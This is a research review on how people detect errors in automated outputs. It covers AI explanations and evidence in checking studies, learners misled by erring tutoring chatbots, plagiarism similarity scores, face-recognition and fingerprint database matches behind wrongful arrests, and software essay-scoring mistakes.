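Researchers can set tasks whose answers they know, have an AI get some of them wrong and count how many errors people catch. In real cases, the correct answer may never be known for certain, such as who wrote a suspicious essay. A good checking aid leads people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Many aids raise or lower both rates together, making people more trusting or more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

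### Explanations and links

Early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this had happened only where the AI alone was more accurate than people, whether or not they had its help. In that situation, anyone who agrees with the AI more often will score higher, even without learning to spot its errors. They therefore ran experiments on three sets of tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

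Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied the same problem using answers from language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, unless people noticed inconsistencies in the explanations. When answers included links to sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

Yet participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026). They suspect the links helped mainly because the sources looked credible. This could explain why people accepted more right answers, but credible-looking links should also have led them to accept more wrong ones, so the minority who opened the links may account for much of the benefit. The researchers had also chosen good sources, and Kim and colleagues don't expect broken or worthless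 links to help.

### Evidence beside the answer

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the answer. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI labeled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Its verdicts were wrong half the time. Participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw only the verdict and the percentage, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click.

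Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a clear difference. Explanations replaced some of the reading, since 83% of the people who saw no explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% in the other two groups. Because all three groups had the evidence, the experiment couldn't measure how much the evidence itself helped.

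In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence available to participants. The 162 participants checked 15 answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula picked as sharing the most words with the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model and couldn't open the article.

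| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong ones. People accepted 0.7r + 0.3m of all answers, and 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m) of their judgments were correct. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6m − 0.3, so

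$$m = \frac{\text{accepted} - \text{correct} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 60%. These figures are approximate because not every participant saw exactly 30% wrong answers.

People who read the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The difference in catching errors was 1.18 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The three groups' overall accuracy still did not differ significantly, because most answers were right and accepting nearly everything kept the average up. The paragraphs made people somewhat more suspicious than the full article did, but in both groups the acceptance rate was about 65 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 39 points in the group that read explanations.

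The explanations were unusually one-sided because Irons and colleagues had told the language model to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation from a model that had looked for errors might have done less harm.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, but people with the full article did better on lists and summaries than people with explanations. A few paragraphs or a short explanation can easily leave out what a reader needs to check a summary.

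The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether explanations do harm, most likely because Warren and colleagues let everyone open the evidence, while people who saw an explanation in the other experiment had nothing to compare it with. The tasks also differed, so a better test would give some participants both an explanation and the full article.

### Deciding to check

In ordinary use, nobody asks people to judge an answer, so they first have to decide that it needs checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer (scepticism), verifying it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or look it up and still miss the error. All 18 studies listed in their review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

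Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when checking was optional. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

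Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened any. The chatbot's correctness had no detectable effect on whether they looked. People searched more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the best predictor was how much they trusted chatbots in general. Those who trusted them more searched less. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have lost trust because they had looked and found errors.

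People who opened more web pages were not more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answers they found in search results as the chatbot's wrong answers, so someone who searched for confirmation could easily find the same mistake. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot named a type of mosquito, but the right answer was a particular tigress. A check helps little if the second source tends to make the same error as the first. People who consulted another AI tool did somewhat better overall, though mainly on questions that the first chatbot had answered correctly.

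Some participants talked to a friendlier chatbot that used emojis and called each question amazing. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high for the friendlier version as for the neutral one, after adjusting for other differences. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers tested many factors and the effect on accuracy was not significant.

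When the chatbot was wrong, people who considered themselves familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it. They rated their own familiarity, and a little knowledge may be enough to make a plausible mistake sound right. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about chatbots and AI caught more of the errors.

A general warning that an AI can make mistakes is the easiest remedy for a company to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that it works. In one study they review, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with its standard warning as without it. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study these descriptions helped people catch errors on three kinds of task.

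A warning may also change people's behaviour without leading them to check answers. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) gave 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo a maths tutor in the form of a cartoon fox. Pupils who read that the fox could make mistakes asked it for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 among those told only to read its messages carefully. The fox made no mistakes, so the study could not test whether the warned pupils would catch one.

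### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they can accept an AI's answer. The software may delay the answer or ask for the person's own judgment first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021 on decisions about nutrition. According to Zhu and colleagues, cognitive forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. This can happen if people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

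Trying a problem first may also help people learn more from an AI's explanation. *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations helped people learn, and helped most when people had tried the problems themselves first.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) interrupt users and also give them something to check. Their software answers questions about food and health from a database of facts extracted from scientific papers, and it shows the retrieved facts before the answer. They designed it after watching five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to start from the chatbot's answer and to trust the tables too much. In one example, the system was asked whether spinach is good for gout but looked up gout and not spinach, and the only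 sign of this failure was that spinach was missing from a table.

Six people with experience in food science then tried the new software. They examined evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies to their source, but the study can't show that they caught more errors, because it had so few users and no comparison group. Users also had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the retrieved evidence if they didn't already know it.

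### A score for explanations

Zhu and colleagues call an explanation's power to help people tell right answers from wrong ones error verifiability. To measure it, they have a rater judge a model's answer twice, once from the answer alone and once with the model's reasoning. They sort the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the reasoning. In each group, they work out how often raters who see the reasoning judge correctly. The score is the mean of these four shares:

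$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4}{4}$$

For example, two of the models tested were OLMo2-7B, a small model that answered 56% of a set of exam questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one that answered 83%. The last column is for an imaginary rater who accepts every answer after seeing the reasoning.

| The model's answer | Judgment without the reasoning | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | Accepts everything |
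|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (mistake) | 0.479 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.844 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Right | Rejected (mistake) | 0.405 | 0.932 | 1 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.890 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The score gives wrong answers as much total weight as right ones, however rare the wrong ones are. Someone who accepts every answer catches no errors and so scores only 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time. Someone who rejects every answer also scores 0.5.

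DeepSeek-V3's reasoning led raters to accept nearly all of its answers. After seeing it, they still rejected only 27.5% of the wrong answers they had rejected without it. The larger model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its reasoning was much less useful for spotting them.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors tend to be on harder ones, where any rater would struggle. The raters were three small language models, which could think for up to 256 tokens when they saw only the answer but had to judge the reasoning immediately, so some of the drop may come from the lost thinking time.

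Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it best matched the judgments of their 19 students. The models' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. The students had passed a mathematics test and could judge most answers without the reasoning, so they were not typical of people who need an AI to solve such problems. Reasoning might help or mislead people more when they can't solve the problem at all, and these results can't show which.

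Training a model on human preferences had no consistent effect on the score. For one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, this training raised accuracy on primary-school arithmetic from 66% to 82%, while the score fell from 0.85 to 0.82. On three harder collections, accuracy rose and the score rose slightly. More accurate models usually scored lower, but on competition mathematics Llama4-Maverick answered 90% of the problems correctly and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.83.

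Rewriting the reasoning in numbered steps, in a more formal style or more briefly did not reliably help. Making the model sound unsure when it had low confidence did not reliably help either, because models often had high confidence in wrong answers. Two methods that added information from outside the original answer did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The gains were modest, at most 0.09, and the second method required the reader to trust the stronger model's marks.

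### Planted errors

Researchers have increasing trouble finding AI errors to test people on. When Irons and colleagues had a model extract facts from three articles, all 15 answers were right, so they had to instruct it to write plausible but wrong ones, such as Alberta instead of Scotland. Yazan and colleagues wanted to reuse questions that chatbots had gotten wrong, but found that newer models could answer most of them. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a current model makes on its own.

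Planted errors were also common, appearing in 30% of answers in one experiment and half in two others. A lawyer whose software is wrong once in 200 answers may go weeks without seeing an error, and none of these experiments shows whether such a person would keep checking. Participants typically worked for 17 to 30 minutes at ordinary survey rates, and their wrong judgments harmed nobody. People checking a court filing or a prescription have far more reason to be careful, but they may also be tired, rushed or used to trusting the tool.

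The instructions also affect the result. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to direct attention to the AI's verdict. People may have opened documents so often partly because the task gave them little else to do.

All these experiments also need a known answer, which usually means that evidence for it exists somewhere. That answer can change later. Shortly after Yazan and colleagues finished collecting data, new figures changed the answer to their question about which country has the most forest per person. But a teacher who wants to check who wrote an essay may have no document to open, so the benefits of showing evidence don't apply to a detector's score.

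### Learners who can't tell

Students often ask an AI about a subject because they don't know it yet. Tiffany Li and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, could use an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under each answer, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

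On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error by the chatbot. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their results suggest that most did not notice. They got 25–30% of the practice problems right when the chatbot had made errors, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of more than 30 percentage points is hard to explain by those differences alone.

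Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This takes no extra effort and works well for experts, but beginners may know too little to notice a conflict, or may hold a false belief that matches the error. Other participants were new to the topic and so assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. The chatbot's errors did more harm to learners with less prior knowledge, and non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors.

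Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, also found that knowledge helps. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems and randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners who had scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and spent more time working out what was wrong. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that people learned more from wrong explanations than from seeing only the correct answers, though less than from correct explanations.

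These results are compatible with Li's, because a learner can benefit from an error after noticing it. Some errors are easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a model that marked "0.30 euro" wrong because the expected answer was 30 cents. Most students would see that their answer was correct. In other cases, the model gave a convincing but wrong explanation of a statistical concept, and a student still learning the concept would have little reason to doubt it.

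Asking learners whether a tool made mistakes is a poor way to find out. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), most people who used an AI assistant with lecture videos reported no wrong answers, and nobody told the assistant it had made an error. The researchers doubted these reports because most of the material was new to the participants, so they had two experts review the answers. The experts found that most answers had no factual errors, but some did.

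Even when learners notice a mistake, they may excuse it. Computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reported five mistakes by tutors they believed were human and five by tutors they believed were AI. They thought less of a tutor who made a mistake, but usually explained the mistake away. One student said that AI just doesn't remember a lot, and another said that humans make mistakes.

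The people who most need an answer are often the least able to check it, but they may also gain the most from accepting it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and nobody rejects its right answers. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone and catches 80% of the AI's errors would be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 94% of the time with the AI's help. A beginner who is right 30% of the time alone and catches 15% of the errors would be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 81% of the time. The beginner gains 51 percentage points and the expert four, even though the beginner misses most of the errors. Relying on the AI may be sensible for someone who just needs an answer. But a student also has to understand the subject, and a wrong explanation can lead to mistakes in later work on the same topic.

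A later study by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors in logic, perhaps because there was less text to examine, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always sounded unsure led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, with mixed effects on learning. Learners still can't tell which answer to look up if the chatbot expresses doubt about all of them.

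In the Stevens News article, Li suggests that students use such chatbots for later work, such as preparing for a test, rather than when they first learn a concept. Students can catch more of the errors by then, though they also need the explanations less.

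## How well people judge a match placed before them

Showing people two matched items side by side is a safeguard only if they compare them and can tell a true match from a false one. Turnitin leaves the comparison and the judgment to its users, and Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, describes its results as leads.

### Stopping at the percentage

Some university staff seem to check only the similarity score. The University of Derby warns that some users think the percentage alone shows plagiarism. The University of South Australia's *Online Teaching and Learning Guides* recommend opening every report but note that this may not be feasible in large courses. Grace (2019) asked nursing lecturers what prompts them to investigate an assignment. Their answers varied and included blocks of colour in the report.

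*The use of turnitin in the higher education sector* (2019) analysed policies from public universities across South Africa and interviews with members of their plagiarism committees, and concluded that the universities mistake text matching for plagiarism detection. None of these sources reports how many markers skip the matched passages.

Some institutions have written a similarity percentage into their rules. India's 2018 national regulations set no penalty for students up to 10% and require a revised submission between 10% and 40%, according to Zee Business' *Plagiarism* (2018). The regulations themselves, the University Grants Commission's *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions* (2018), allow penalties only once misconduct has been "established without doubt", so somebody should still read the passages. But the University of Hyderabad,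 which adopted the regulations for research degrees, simply tells students that it permits a similarity index of only 10%. Ten percent of an 80,000-word thesis is 8,000 words, which could be a chapter copied from one book or hundreds of unrelated short phrases.

### Eight teachers and five extracts

Teachers who read the passages may still disagree about them. Pecorari and Shaw (2010), in *University teachers discussing plagiarism*, showed eight teachers at Swedish universities five extracts from British master's dissertations in biology. Each extract appeared above its source, with the shared words in red. The teachers judged whether the student had used the source appropriately.

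| Extract | Words also in the source | Source named? | Appropriate | Borderline or depends | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 37 | No | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 of 28 | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | All except the citation | Yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 26 of 27 | No | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 283 of 311 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The teachers agreed only on the fifth extract, though only three of them called it plagiarism, one hesitantly. They also gave conflicting reasons. Two teachers approved of the citation in the second extract, while a third objected that the student had cited a secondary source. Fearn (2010), in *Is it plagiarism?*, quotes Pecorari as saying that no two lecturers gave the same response. This must refer partly to their reasons, because two pairs of teachers gave identical verdicts on all five extracts.

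Eight teachers are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and they saw short extracts without the rest of the dissertation. But they disagreed about what a student may do with a source, not about which words matched. A university can settle that question with a clearer rule, and an accused student can argue about it.

### Picking a face from a list

People often misjudge whether two faces belong to the same person. Face recognition software compares a photograph with every picture in a database and returns the most similar ones as a candidate list. The Australian Passport Office uses such software to find people who apply for a second passport under another name, and its staff check the lists.

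White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people judge the matches that such software proposes. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and a list of eight candidates that the software had found among more than a million passport pictures. In half of the lists, the researchers had replaced the least similar candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

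Passport officers who routinely check such lists gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Guessing among the nine possible answers would be right about 11% of the time, so both groups could see some resemblance. But always answering "none of them" would have scored 50%, because half of the lists contained no match. Participants had 18 seconds per list, but students in an earlier experiment had no time limit and did no better, scoring 39% to 45% depending on the applicants' age.

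Seven specialist examiners, who analyse faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often than the others but overlooked the applicant just as often. Years of employment made no difference to accuracy in either group of staff, although individuals' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The photographs of adult applicants were taken almost ten years apart on average, which made the true matches hard to recognise. The age gap can't explain why people also picked a face so often when the applicant wasn't in the list. White and colleagues suggest that the software made the task harder by finding strangers who looked unusually similar. The error rate was only 30% in an earlier study, for which people, not software, had selected the strangers' faces from a much smaller collection.

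Comparing a photograph with a living person is also difficult. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

### Why a larger database finds closer strangers

Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If f is this rate and the database holds N people other than the culprit, a search produces N × f false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The last column of the table assumes that the culprit is also in the database and that the software always finds them.

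| Strangers in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Share of all matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 50,000,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | 2% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more culprits. Software that always returns its eight best candidates applies no threshold, and if each person appears in the database only once, at least seven of the eight are the wrong person.

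A person who then looks at the candidates may not catch the error, because the software has selected them for their resemblance. Suppose a detective would mistake one stranger in 10,000 for the person in a blurred video image. If ordinary police work produces five innocent suspects, the chance that at least one of them would fool the detective is about 0.05%. A database of 50 million people contains about 5,000 who would, and the search tends to put them at the top of the list. The detective's agreement that the first candidate looks right therefore adds little to the software's result, just as a second AI-writing detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

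White and colleagues may have seen this effect in their own data. Participants correctly judged 48.1% of white applicants and 52.3% of the others, although earlier studies had found that people make more errors with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had a larger pool to search for lookalikes of white applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

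Better software does not remove the problem. It is more likely to find the culprit if the culprit is in the database, but otherwise it may return strangers who look even more like the culprit.

### Arrests after a match

In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. According to her lawsuit, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, a detective had relied on a Clearview AI match without corroborating it. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota, and no witness from the banks had identified her.

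The lawsuit alleges that the detective never reviewed her travel or financial records, which would have shown that she was in Tennessee. It also alleges that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the bank footage does not. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026.

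Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, had a similar experience in Florida. Software listed him as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the suspect was supposedly a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the town. Dillon also alleges that the investigating officer did not consider this and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

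Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His complaint says the department's own policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. A federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

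A police officer in Reno, Nevada, explained away evidence that a facial recognition match was wrong. A casino's software had matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department and arrested him. The officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

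Most of these details come from the plaintiffs' lawsuits, and courts have yet to decide many of the claims. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States after a face recognition match. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed correct matches and how many mistakes never came to light. In all four cases, the decisive check concerned where the person had been or who they were, and nobody had to compare faces to make it.

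### The fingerprint from Madrid

Experts can make the same kind of mistake. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for a match in its database of prints from more than 47 million people. The candidates included Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Three FBI examiners decided the print was his, and an expert chosen by his lawyers agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail. The FBI withdrew the identification after Spanish police traced the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

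*Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concludes that the search worked as its designers intended. The search looks for the closest prints, so if the true source is not in the database, it finds other people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. Up to ten features of Mayfield's fingerprint resembled Daoud's in position and arrangement, and the investigators knew of no earlier case with more than eight or nine.

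The first examiner then saw further similarities that did not exist. He had marked seven features in the Madrid print before the search. After looking at Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it. Daoud's print later showed that his original marking was correct for four of the five. He charted 15 points of agreement in all, five of which corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger.

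Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner, told the investigators about 25 to 30 mistaken identifications he had encountered in 14 years on a board that reviewed complaints. All but one had started with a computer search. This doesn't give an error rate, because many correct identifications also start that way, but we would expect this pattern if large searches produce close lookalikes.

### The order of the list

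In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a computer's ranking influences fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates as part of their normal casework, and the examiners did not know they were in a study. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom. Each examiner compared 160 prints from the study with the candidates listed for each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners.

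Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was first in the list. Overall, they failed to identify it about equally often wherever it appeared, between 26% and 31% of the time. But when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was lower in the list. Changing the numerical scores beside the candidates had less influence than changing their order.

The 49 false identifications clustered at the top of the list, and 37 of them may have been clerical errors, such as clicking the wrong button. The other 12 amount to 0.02% of comparisons. But each search produces a whole list of candidates, and 12 errors in 3,680 lists is about one error per 300 lists. The candidates came from a database of only about 3,000 people, so a national database might well produce more errors.

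The clustering alone does not prove that the ranking swayed examiners, because the strangers at the top were usually also the most similar. The best evidence comes from lists that contained the true match. In the 20-candidate lists, examiners made four false identifications when the true match was further down, all of the first or second candidate. Four is a small number, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment.

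### When a comparison deserves trust

Long exact matches between texts are much more reliable than matches between faces because each additional word makes coincidence less likely. Suppose that a database contains a trillion words and that each additional matching word cuts the chance of coincidence to a tenth. A given run of six words would then be expected to turn up by chance about a million times, and a run of 25 words, roughly 149 characters, about 10⁻¹³ times. One extra word would offset a tenfold increase in the size of the database. The assumption fails for proverbs and legal formulas, which many people repeat word for word. A detective can't add detail to a blurred video image in the same way, so a larger database directly increases the risk of a coincidental match.

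The judge's skill matters more for faces than for text. Anyone who can read can confirm that 25 words are the same, but the passport officers' results show that people may not learn to match faces even with daily practice. White and colleagues therefore recommend testing staff on realistic lists and selecting those who do well. Even the specialist examiners in their study were wrong about three lists in ten, so a face match isn't enough for an arrest even when the judges are well chosen.

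Examiners can also protect their judgement by recording what they see before they look at a candidate. If Mayfield's examiner had been required to explain every change to his original seven features, he might have noticed that he was fitting the evidence to the suspect. A panel of fingerprint experts that reviewed the case recommended fuller records and second opinions from examiners who do not know the first opinion. A second opinion is worth much less without this separation, which also matters for the European rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches. Dror and Wertheim note that software could easily show candidates in random order, but they want more research first because the ranking contains useful information.

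Independent evidence can make up for a weak comparison. In the database of 50 million strangers, the culprit was one of about 51 people who matched. If phone records show that the culprit and only one in 1,000 of the strangers were near the bank that day, the expected number of innocent matches falls from 50 to 0.05, and a match who was near the bank is the culprit about 95% of the time. This works only if the evidence doesn't depend on the same resemblance. A witness who picks the suspect out of a photo line-up adds little, because a lookalike close enough to match in the software can also fool the witness. Evidence that the suspect was 1,200 miles away can rule the match out, however similar the two faces look.

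## Records of automated results in use: marks, court filings and medical notes

Records from schools, courts and hospitals give some idea of whether teachers, lawyers and doctors check automated results when they could. Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to judge an AI's answers, these people have other work to do. Most of the records list errors that somebody caught, so they are better evidence of how people come to check a result or skip checking it than of how often they do either.

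### A zero that should have been a six

Software scores the essays in MCAS, Massachusetts' state school tests, using essays marked by people as examples. In 2025, a temporary fault caused it to score about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays wrongly, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state education department said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

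The department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report mistakes. In mid-July, a primary school teacher in Lowell discovered that some marks did not fit the pupils' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One mark was off by one point, another by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

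People also score 10% of the essays as a check on the software. If the department picks these at random, about 140 of the faulty marks should have been among them, yet the investigation began only after Lowell complained. One faulty mark in more than 500 is easy to miss among ordinary disagreements, since two careful readers often differ by a point. The state average would not have revealed the fault either, because it would have fallen by less than 0.006 points even if each of the 1,400 essays had lost three points. The teacher had a much easier task, because anyone who reads a good essay can see that a mark of zero is wrong.

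A reader can verify an essay mark only within a margin. Rereading the essay can show that 0 out of 7 is wrong, but not that 5 is right and 4 is wrong. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software deducted points without good reason, such as when pupils quoted the reading passage without quotation marks, though some teachers would deduct a point for that too.

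### Second readings in Texas

Texas has used scoring software for most of its state test essays since December 2023. According to The Austin Chronicle, the software marks every essay written in English, and people then recheck about a quarter of them. The state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023. In New Jersey, the contractor expected people to score about 25% of responses in 2026.

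Which essays people score matters as much as how many they score. Texas's software sends an essay to a person if the mark falls between two scores or the language is unfamiliar. This helps with essays that are difficult for the software to score, but it misses a good essay that the software gives a zero with high confidence. A random sample includes confident mistakes in proportion to how often they occur.

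Two Texas districts asked for people to rescore tests that software had marked. Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests, and about a third received higher scores. In Arlington, results rose at 38 schools, in some cases enough to lift the school's official grade from F to D. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, finds this concerning but not decisive as evidence that the software marks too harshly.

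DeMatthews is right to be cautious. Suppose a second human reader would raise 15% of a first reader's marks and lower another 15%. A district that sends in only the essays it considers undermarked would then see more than 15% of those marks rise, even if the software were as good as a person. A fairer test would have people rescore a random sample without seeing the first mark. Texas says it regularly compares the software's scores with human scores and will stop and rescore if they diverge. DeMatthews worries that such monitoring may not last because "people stop checking."

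Agreement studies make this comparison on a larger scale. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, score 13,121 school essays that trained raters had already marked from 1 to 6. GPT-4o's average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the raters, according to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*. The raters gave the top mark to 732 essays, and GPT-4o gave it to three.

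A school could correct for a model that marks everyone 0.9 points too low by adding 0.9 to each score. But GPT-4o marked Asian American students about another quarter of a point lower, and this correction would not close that gap. Marked examples might have improved the model's scoring, but the researchers gave it none, and newer models may agree with people more closely. Even if a model agreed with human raters perfectly on average, a teacher could not tell from that whether one pupil's 3 should be a 4. Human marks are the closest thing to ground truth for an essay, but they are also judgements, so these studies measure whether software marks as people do.

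### Rulings that don't exist

Checking whether a ruling exists takes a lawyer a few minutes and requires no judgement. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite rulings invented by a chatbot. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

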